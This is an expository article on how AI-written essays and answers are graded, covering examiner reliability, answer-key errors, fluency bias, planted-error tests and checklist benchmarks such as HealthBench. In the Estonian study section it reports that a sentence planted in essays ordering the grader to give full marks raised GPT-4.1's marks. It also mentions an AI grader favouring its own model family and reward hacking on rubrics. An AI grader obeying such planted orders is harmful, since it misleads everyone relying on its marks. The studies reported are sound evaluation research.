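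The examiners' low alpha partly reflects the lack of a calibration session. The researchers deliberately left it out because they wanted to measure the disagreement that exists when a study relies on one expert's marks. An exam board would probably have caught the disagreement over the missing section. AQA's examiners mark sample answers and discuss unexpected ones before the real marking begins, and they must refer any unusual answers they find later to the lead examiner. One ruling on the missing section would have brought the examiners' marks much closer together, though it would still have been a choice about what the exam should reward.

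### One expert per subject in the Japanese bar exam

Marks were much lower in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026). The study gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model answered every question three times, once with no help, once with sample answers, and once with sample answers plus the relevant statutes. Law faculty members graded each of the 189 answers as a whole, considering how well it identified the issues, applied the law and organised its argument.

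The average was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 means automatic failure. The experts rated 5.3% of the answers "good", 9.0% "adequate" and the rest "poor". Claude 3 Opus did best, averaging 37.1 when it had the statutes. Sample answers made the models less likely to write in bullet points, but the experts complained almost as often as without them that the answers applied the law poorly to the facts.

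Only one expert marked each subject, so examiner agreement can't be calculated. GPT-4o averaged between 0.7 and 5.3 in civil law and between 17.0 and 25.0 in constitutional law. The difference could reflect the model's knowledge, the questions or the two professors' standards. The experts also had no human answers to mark, so nobody knows what marks they would have given a passing candidate. Choi and colleagues advise caution in comparing the marks with real candidates' results. The evidence that these models wrote weak answers is fairly strong, because seven experts in seven subjects all marked them low. But the exact average provides little evidence of how far they were from passing, and none about the models of late 2026.

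A law graduate separately checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, which includes misquotations of real cases as well as invented cases. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false. These labels also came from one person, although checking a citation is easier than judging the quality of an argument.

The model with the most false citations, o3, did not get the lowest marks. About 30% of its mentions of laws and precedents were false, compared with 11% of GPT-4o's, yet o3 averaged about 30 points and GPT-4o about 17. o3 also made more than three times as many correct mentions as GPT-4o, which may have earned it credit. The experts commented on invented sources in o3's answers only seven times, while the law graduate found 539 false mentions in them. Comments were optional, so the experts may have noticed more than they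 wrote down. Still, finding out whether a model invents cases requires checking its citations separately from the essay mark.

### When the candidate is better than the answer key

The Thai and Japanese examiners knew more law than most of the candidates. But as models improve, the reference answer can become the weakest part of a test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A world expert in the right field would typically need about a day or less for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web.

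Astra's first score was lower because Chandra and colleagues counted several of its answers as wrong when they differed from the specialists'. They then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases.

Errors in an answer key matter more as the candidate's ability increases. Suppose that 5% of the key is wrong, that the candidate's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, and that two wrong answers never match. A candidate who is right 60% of the time loses marks on 43% of the questions, and only about 7% of those losses are correct answers marked wrong. A candidate who is right 98% of the time loses marks on 6.9% of the questions, and about 71% of those losses are correct answers marked wrong. The key is good enough to assess the weaker candidate but not to measure how often the stronger one is wrong.

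In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model. In one grading error, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

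The corrected scores are much higher, but some depend on which questions the physicists reviewed. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists checked only the 98 questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of these as faulty. The model had already received credit at least once on 104 of the 116 remaining questions, and nobody had checked the answer keys for those 104. Removing so many questions that the model had failed raises its score even if its ability is the same. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the excluded questions correctly.

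Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, is better evidence. The physicists reviewed all 50, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

An essay grader can also penalize a correct answer. Under the Thai rubric, an answer whose conclusion differs from the model answer's can earn at most 4 out of 10, however good its reasoning, so a candidate who correctly disagreed with the examiners would fail the question. English exam boards face a similar risk when they check examiners against answers that already have an official mark. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that the official mark may be wrong if most examiners give a different one.

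### A grading procedure

Using two graders is the oldest remedy for unreliable essay marks, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 exam scripts. The average correlation between individual teachers' marks was 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when the researchers averaged the marks in pairs. Another study found that adding a second examiner helped most, and that a third and fourth helped less. More recent studies, including one that used 512,224 marks, found only small improvements from double marking.

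Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability more than double marking, at much lower cost. Cost matters less to a researcher marking 50 answers than to an exam board marking millions, and a second mark also shows where the rubric has gaps. Those gaps may appear only in particular answers, as they did in Thailand. In *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, Pinot de Moira (2013) likewise found that most variation in reliability came from peculiarities of individual answers.

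Averaging is not always the right way to combine two marks. The average of A's 1 and B's 7 is 4, which would put the first disputed answer in the "somewhat acceptable" tier, where neither examiner placed it. A critic in 1967 called multiple marking "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Defenders answered that an average is valid if the examiners broadly agree. A and B did so on most answers, but not on the one they marked 1 and 7.

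A researcher who wants to grade a model's essays could proceed as follows:

1. **Test the key and the rubric.** Ask a second expert to answer each question without seeing the model answer, and resolve any differences. Decide in advance how to treat awkward cases, such as a correct conclusion without the main authority. A checklist of separate criteria can help with this.
2. **Blind the graders.** Mix the model's answers with human ones in the same format, remove the names and shuffle them. Polished prose may still give a model away or earn marks of its own. The two authors who marked GPT-4's bar essays knew what they were marking.
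3. **Calibrate.** Have the graders mark a few practice answers separately, then discuss the differences and add each ruling to the rubric. Keep the marks from before the discussion, because they show how much the original rubric left open.
4. **Mark everything twice.** Each grader should work alone. GPT-4's markers agreed on their marks together, so nobody can calculate how far apart they would have been. Include a few answers that already have agreed marks, to check whether standards drift.
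5. **Investigate large differences.** Set a tolerance beforehand, such as two marks out of ten, and average the marks that fall within it. Send the rest to a third expert, who should decide whether a grader slipped, the rubric has a gap or the key is wrong. After any change to the rubric or the key, re-mark every answer it affects, including those that had earned full marks.
6. **Check citations separately.** Report the share that are invented and the share that are misquoted.
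7. **Test any LLM judge on the double-marked answers.** Give it the same materials as the human graders, run it several times and compare it with each of them individually. Read its justifications wherever the humans disagreed.
8. **Report the disagreement.** Publish both sets of marks, the percent agreement, and kappa or alpha with an interval, for each question as well as overall. If a pass depends on one reading of the rubric, give the result under both readings.

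## Finding out whether graders reward fluent writing

Two graders can agree on an essay's mark and both give it more than its content earns because it reads well. With language models, this leniency toward fluent writing is the main concern, since a model can write smoothly about law it has misunderstood. To detect it, a tester has to vary the writing and the content separately and see how much each changes the mark.

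### Why good prose passes for good thinking

In essays by people, fluency, length and good content tend to go together. A student who understands a topic usually has more to write about it and writes more clearly, so a grader in a hurry can judge by the prose and still be right most of the time. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) studied two writing tasks from a well-known collection of school essays. Human graders tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes, although the correlations were weak.

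Some grading software depends on the same link. ETS, which runs the GRE, scores the test's essays with human raters and a program called e-rater. The program counts grammar and punctuation errors and measures average word length. Its "organization" feature is the logarithm of the number of discourse units (roughly, the separate steps of the essay), and its "development" feature is the logarithm of their average length. None of these features tests whether an argument is sound.

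Fluent writing is weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a model, which can produce long, grammatical and well-organised sentences on a subject it gets wrong. Human readers may also trust such text too much. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment in which models answered in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and paid online raters recorded whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The raters missed some errors overall, but they missed more in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

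First impressions seem to affect judgments of accuracy too. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters rightly called it irrelevant. But they were also more likely to call it factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question asked. The raters were not trained examiners, and the researchers expect precise instructions and more knowledgeable raters to reduce the problem. The researchers also present preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive, which would widen the gap between how reliable an answer sounds and how reliable it is.

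### Two thousand GRE essays

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of human and automatic marks for AI essays. Ten models each wrote 100 essays on each of two GRE topics, 2,000 in all. Professional GRE raters marked the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that models had written them, and the automatic scorer e-rater marked them too. The table shows the average marks for six of the models.

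| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models higher marks than the human raters did. For nine of them the difference was less than a point, which could mean that e-rater scores any essay slightly higher. That doesn't explain the gap for Llama 1, since the human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less and e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. The models' average scores span almost three points with human raters but only 1.3 with e-rater, so anyone relying on e-rater would greatly underestimate how much the models differed.

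Zhong and colleagues explain that ETS developed e-rater on human essays, where its language features predict human marks well enough. The AI essays had almost faultless language but shallow content, which the human raters noticed. The marks fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody changed an essay's content while keeping its language the same. The study does show that a grading method can work for people but fail for models.

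### An AI judge in Poland

Unlike e-rater, a language model used as a judge can follow an argument, but it may not check it. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In one part, candidates write a judgment on a case, marked out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. To pass, they need at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. The examining committee marked the models' judgments, and the researchers then had GPT-4o mark them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

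| Candidate | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language: committee | Language: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed under the official grading but passed easily under GPT-4o's. The graders disagreed most on the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every model 28. According to Karp and colleagues, even the committee at first thought the judgments looked legally valid. On closer reading, it found misapplied and non-existent provisions and incoherent reasoning.

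Fluent writing explains only part of GPT-4o's generous marking. The committee found Bielik's judgment so terse that it was hard to understand and gave it 3 out of 10 for language, yet GPT-4o gave it 85 in total. GPT-4o seems not to have checked the law properly in any of the judgments, well written or not. Marking substance and language separately, which should keep style from affecting the other marks, did not help. The evidence is limited to three judgments and one AI grader, a model from 2024. The committee also seems to have known that models wrote the judgments, which may have made it stricter.

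### An AI judge in Estonia

A study of Estonian essays is often cited for the opposite result, near-perfect marks for a model. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for a trial of the school-leaving exam. An AI grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the remaining essay 26. Human graders gave the students an average of 13.95 points, and none of the 764 student essays got full marks from both of its graders.

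However, the AI grader was also GPT-4.1, and no person marked the 20 essays. The researchers had turned the grading rubric into writing instructions for the model. The AI essays averaged 13 points more than the students had received from human graders. But the AI grader gave the students 18.2, about four points more than the human graders did, so the AI essays' lead is just under nine points when the AI grader marks both sets. That lead could reflect better essays, writing tailored to the rubric, or a preference for text like the grader's own. Human marks for the 20 essays would have helped to separate these explanations.

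The study's other results show that leniency depends on both the grader and the exam. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 marked the school-leaving essays 4.7 points higher than people did, and a prompt that warned against leniency reduced this only to 4.3. On essays by ninth-grade pupils, GPT-4.1 was 1.7 points more generous than people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was 3.7 points harsher. Karjus and colleagues also added a sentence to 100 ninth-grade essays ordering the grader to give full marks. This raised GPT-4.1's marks by an average of 6.4 points, so anyone using an AI grader should check the essays for such instructions.

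### Human markers who didn't know

In summer 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in Britain secretly submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to the online exams of five undergraduate psychology modules. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) report that the markers flagged only four for any kind of misconduct, so 94% went undetected. On average, the undetected scripts scored a little more than five percentage points higher than real students' scripts, or just over half a classification band. The markers used a rubric, and marking teams had practised on sample scripts.

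This doesn't prove that the markers rewarded style, because nobody checked independently whether the scripts deserved their grades. Most of the scripts consisted of short answers of about 160 words, and GPT-4 may have covered the material better than the students did. Some of the students may also have used AI. The three AI essays in the one final-year module got grades toward the lower end of the students' range, perhaps because the module demanded more abstract reasoning, but Scarfe and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so few.

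### The 2025 olympiad

Experts who check every step can mark confident answers very harshly. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. The four markers had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on problems from the previous year, and two of them marked each solution independently against a detailed scheme.

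The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some called crucial steps "trivial" without proving them, and the markers gave no credit for the confident tone.

AI graders gave much higher marks than the experts, even when they had the marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. Averaged over the eleven models, the experts gave 4.6 points, o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. In the most extreme case, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points and the experts gave them 0.9. The marks from o4-mini were closest to the experts', but it gave 41.3% more points to solutions by OpenAI models, its own family.

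Presentation may have influenced o3-mini's marks. It gave its highest mark, 23.8, to the model QwQ, whose solutions were often simple and easy to follow but earned only 1.2 points from the experts. It gave its lowest marks to two models that tended to offer several solutions at once or set them out chaotically. Petrov and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by tidying up the chaotic solutions.

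In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) records. The low marks from that spring therefore don't indicate what current models can prove, but they still show that trained markers can avoid being swayed by fluent writing, at least in mathematics, where an expert can check each step. This is harder with a history essay, where a claim may be vague or one-sided without being false.

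### Length and tone in newer AI judges

Early studies found that AI judges favoured long answers. For newer judges, the results depend on how researchers measure the bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011). But these were ordinary answers that differed in content as well as length. A judge could also reward padding in some pairs and penalise it in others and still have a correlation near zero. The researchers limit the finding to this benchmark and the one rubric they used.

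Lengthening answers on purpose shows more clearly whether graders prefer length. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) tested five judges this way and scored them on a scale where zero means no preference for length. Three, including a Llama model, preferred the expanded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the researchers had made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it, all five usually chose the longer one, as they should.

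The result also depends on which answer the tester pads. If only the worse of two answers is padded, a judge that penalizes padding will look unbiased because it still picks the better answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore includes a separate test that pads the better answer. The judges included eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, a typical judge of this kind chose it only 42% of the time, down from 99%.

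That drop probably overstates the bias. In the pairs used for the padding and tone tests, both answers were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding or an angry tone can make an answer less clear, so a changed verdict may have been justified. As with any rubric, the tester has to decide beforehand whether clear writing should count.

Inferring a style bias from low agreement with human graders is also risky. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 grade 60 master's essays, and it gave the same grade as the teachers 35% of the time. Adding detailed criteria to the prompt did not raise agreement, and Lundgren concluded that GPT-4 was mainly judging general features such as language quality. But GPT-4 also gave nearly every essay a grade near the middle of the scale, which would lower agreement whatever it was judging.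 Not all AI graders are lenient, either. The two models that Kundu and Barbosa tested generally gave lower marks than people did, partly because they took more notice of spelling and grammar.

### Testing for leniency with four versions of an answer

The most direct test uses four versions of each answer. The tester starts with a sound answer in plain prose, makes a copy with an error in it, and then rewrites both in more polished prose without changing what they claim. Comparing the marks shows how much the error lowers them, how much the polish raises them, and whether the error lowers the mark less when the prose is polished.

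Take the earlier exam question about the van, where the seller sold it to somebody else without telling the first buyer. The rubric gives three of its ten marks for stating that a withdrawal takes effect only once the buyer learns of it. In the faulty version, the answer states that a withdrawal takes effect as soon as the seller sends it. The conclusion is still correct, because this seller never sent one, so the error should cost exactly the three marks for the rule. Suppose a grader gives these average marks to a set of such answers:

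| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Wrong rule | 5.0 | 7.5 |

In plain prose, the grader deducts the full three marks for the error. In polished prose, the deduction is only one mark. The polish has therefore hidden two marks' worth of error:

(8.0 − 5.0) − (8.5 − 7.5) = 2.0

If a grader added a mark to all four versions, this figure would still be zero. To detect that kind of general leniency, the tester also has to compare the grader's marks with the marks experts agree the answers deserve. The sound answers should not be close to full marks before they are polished. Otherwise, polish can't raise their marks much and will seem to help only the faulty answers.

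### Planting the errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test AI graders. They took reference solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad problems, chose a target mark for each new version, and added errors that would reduce the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Some errors were in a fundamental step, so the solution also lost points later in the proof. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions out of seven. Their marks were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions, and their weighted kappa was 0.76.

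No AI grader agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, the graders had weighted kappas below 0.70 in the main comparison. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. In a closer look at four models, when they marked each solution once, three gave between 1.35 and 2.24 points too many on average, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave 0.69 too few.

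Ospanov and colleagues then tried having the model write an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and repeatedly judge which was fairest. This cut the average error of one model, Kimi-K2.5, from 2.24 points to 0.20. But its weighted kappa rose only from 0.20 to 0.35, so many individual marks must still have been too high or too low. A grader's average can be close to the experts' even if the grader is unreliable. The experiment didn't compare plain and polished versions, so it can't show how much of the leniency came from style.

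Planted errors need checking by an expert who didn't write them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to plant errors in scientific papers, then audited 40 of those errors. The audit classed 33 as real errors, two as not errors and five as ambiguous. A perfect reviewer could therefore have seemed to miss as many as seven of the 40.

### Rewriting the prose

The rewritten versions need the same care, since a small change in wording can alter the meaning. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a study from January 2026, reports that paraphrasing student answers barely affected an AI grader's accuracy, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. But it also reports that some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, and in those cases the grader may have been right to lower the mark. To catch such changes, a second expert can list the claims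 in both versions and discard any pair whose lists differ.

Testers can use the ready-made tests described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which change only an answer's layout, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter with the same facts. Another test reverses the content but keeps the topic and structure, a change any competent grader should notice. Testers can also tell the grader not to mark down style, so that nobody can defend a difference in marks by arguing that style was part of the rubric. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in an experiment where two models graded 60 original answers and 180 altered ones, and were explicitly told not to penalise grammar or informal language.

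Sometimes the test shows that style is not the main cause of a grader's mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 human solutions to mathematics problems that an AI judge had misscored by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judge was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them, so tidying the presentation did little to correct its scores.

### Giving the versions to graders

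A human grader should see only one version of each answer, because anyone who has found the error once will look for it again. With four graders, each can mark a different version of every answer, and the tester can rotate the versions so that everyone marks the same number of each. This prevents one strict grader from making a particular version look worse. An AI judge can mark all four versions, but each in a separate session. No grader, human or AI, should know that the answers contain planted errors.

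The number of answers determines how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the difference in marks between the polished and plain versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. With 36 answers, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√36, or 0.25, so the 95% interval extends about half a mark on either side of the average. With nine answers, it extends at least a full mark. The figure for hidden error combines two such differences, so its interval is about 1.4 times as wide if the two vary independently.

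The tester can then compare this result with the model's lead over human candidates. If polish adds 1.5 marks to a grader's score and the model's essays beat the human ones by one mark, better prose alone could explain the lead, but it is unlikely to fully explain a lead of four marks. If the grader also misses most of the planted errors, neither comparison is very reliable, and the essays need a different grader.

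## Scoring long answers with weighted checklists

To score long answers from AI models, experts now usually write a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task and assign points to them, and an LLM judge decides which ones the answer meets. This is a fine-grained form of analytic marking, and it has largely replaced placing answers in bands. A judge deciding only whether an answer warns against a particular drug has less room to reward good prose than one giving an overall grade. But somebody still has to choose the criteria, weight them and combine the verdicts, and each of those choices can change which answer scores highest.

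### HealthBench

The best-known checklist test is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model writes the next reply in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply earns points for doing things it should, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and loses points for doing things it should avoid, such as suggesting an unsafe dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies.

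Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out this kind of scoring as a formula. If pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, then

score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive pᵢ)

If a reply could earn 20 points, earns 14 and also meets a criterion worth −4, it scores (14 − 4)/20, or 50%.

OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' using *macro-F1*. This measure scores accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the two scores, so a judge can't do well by marking every criterion "met". Perfect agreement gives 1 and random verdicts give about 0.5. GPT-4.1, the judge, got 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians got 0.672 when compared with each other on the same data, so the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

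Physicians' verdicts are not a very high standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in these verdicts was not explained by which physician was grading or which criterion was being applied. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of this variation comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

The comparison with physicians also covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge, which agreed with physicians almost as well as GPT-4.1 did (0.698). But Gemma was more lenient on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the general ones, where it scored one model 6.4 points lower. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced them.

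### What the latest scores mean

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, as corrected in September after a configuration error. The figures in brackets are the scores before adjustment for length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
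| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts points for replies over 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. On the main test, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, so it gains 1.4 points. GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313, so it loses 1.9. GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails by 1.8 after it, so which model ranks higher depends on the rate OpenAI uses.

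Astra's score also ranges from 36.6 to 95.5 depending on the version of the test. The Hard version consists of 1,000 conversations on which earlier models scored low, and the Consensus version uses only the 34 general criteria. None of these percentages indicates how close Astra is to a competent doctor. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used a small Qwen model to judge physicians' own replies against HealthBench criteria, and the replies scored about 0.37. A weak judge may partly explain the low score, but a doctor who writes a brief, sensible reply will also leave many criteria unmet.

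The best model in the original 2025 results scored 60% on the full test, slightly more than Astra's unadjusted score. OpenAI thinks leading models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the test. If so, models may never score near 100%, however good their replies are. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of AI.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Tests for other professions use checklists too. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) has 1,346 tasks from fields including finance, law and education. A language model drafted each checklist from an expert's reference answer, an expert rewrote it, and at least one more expert reviewed it. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, worth 1 to 10 points each. The best model scored 66%, and the average was about 55%. However, ByteDance had asked its experts for tasks with low expected pass rates and kept those that leading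 models did poorly on.

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) stated their selection rule: a scenario stayed in the set only if the three tested models' mean score on it was below 0.60. Clinicians wrote five scenarios with 184 criteria in total, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and experts decided which criteria the replies met. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT 5.4 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37.

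Under that rule, the overall average had to be below 0.60, whatever the models could do. Suppose clinicians write 20 scenarios, and the models average 0.85 on fifteen of them and 0.45 on the other five. Their average across all 20 is 0.75, but the published set contains only the five hard scenarios, so the reported average is 0.45. Chance lowers the figure a little further, since a scenario that would average 0.62 over many runs is included if it scores 0.58 in a single run. The rule would also distort a comparison with a fourth model, because it removes scenarios on which the first three models scored well, regardless of how the fourth would score.

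The study's main finding is that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. The cutoff contributes to this result because the critical criteria carry 540 of the 768 available points. A scenario on which the models met most of them would usually score above 0.60 and be excluded from the set.

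The contrast is also based on just ten trivial criteria. The models met 27% to 45% of the criteria weighted 3 and 24% to 38% of those weighted 4, so the critical criteria were not clearly harder than these two groups. One obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models missed.

Selecting hard tasks is still a good way to find specific weaknesses. In one of the five scenarios, no model recognised that a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood-pressure drug had together damaged the patient's kidneys.

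### Seventeen points out of twenty

Suppose a man who carries nitroglycerin for chest pain asks a chatbot what he can take for erectile dysfunction. Sildenafil is a common treatment, but combining it with nitroglycerin can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure. One reply gets these marks:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the common causes, including heart disease | 4 | Yes |
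| Describes the main treatments, including sildenafil | 4 | Yes |
| Suggests changes to diet, exercise and smoking | 4 | Yes |
| Explains how and when to take the treatments | 3 | Yes |
| Uses plain, respectful language | 2 | Yes |
| Warns against taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin | 3 | No |

The reply earns 17 of 20 points, or 85%, even though it could kill the man. A second reply gives the warning but omits diet, exercise and smoking, and earns 16 points, or 80%. The dangerous reply scores higher because points for any other advice can make up for the missing warning. The next table shows how the two replies would score under other rules.

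| Rule | Reply without the warning | Reply with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Add the points | 85% | 80% |
| Make the warning worth 10 points instead of 3 | 63% | 85% |
| Deduct 10 points for describing sildenafil without the warning | 35% | 80% |
| Give the points for treatments, instructions and warning only if the reply meets all three | 50% | 80% |
| Veto: score zero without the warning | 0% | 80% |

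A heavier weight puts the replies in the right order, but a score of 63% still looks passable. Someone must also decide how much heavier the weight should be. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for using weights set by hand, without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

A veto is closest to how a clinician would see the omission, but it lets a single mistake by the judge give zero to a reply that should pass. With one veto criterion, a judge that wrongly marks met criteria as unmet 5% of the time would fail one in 20 such replies. With five, the share rises to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the mistakes are independent. Testers should reserve vetoes for a few omissions that could cause serious harm, and have a person check each zero. *ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but this general threshold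 can't replace a veto because a reply could pass it while omitting a critical warning.

Rules like these are easy to write as a computer program, which Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein call an *executable rubric*. In their example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program gives points for recommending other antibiotics and deducts points for recommending amoxicillin without a caveat. The same reply always gets the same score, and anyone who can read the code can see how it was calculated.

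It is hard to get a program to understand a reply. Dhole and colleagues had language models turn general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, into Python code, and tested whether the programs could pick the better of two replies. On HealthBench questions, the best program was right 53% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-5.5, given no criteria, was right 64% of the time. The programs did much better on two tests of general writing and argument, where the best scored 75% and 91%.

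A program that searches for the word "nitroglycerin" would miss a warning about "your angina spray". A program written for a single case, with its likely phrasings in mind, might do better than a general one. A tester could also use an LLM judge to check whether the reply meets each criterion, and use code only for the vetoes, branches and arithmetic.

### What the list leaves out

A checklist cannot penalise an error that nobody listed, however it is scored. Experts can list fairly completely what a good reply should contain, but they cannot list every way it could be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 tasks. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a claim to be true, or something to be absent, carried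 8.6%. The corresponding shares in HealthBench were 76.1% and 22.5%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's replies to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about a point, so neither of the two edits that could hurt a patient noticeably affected the score.

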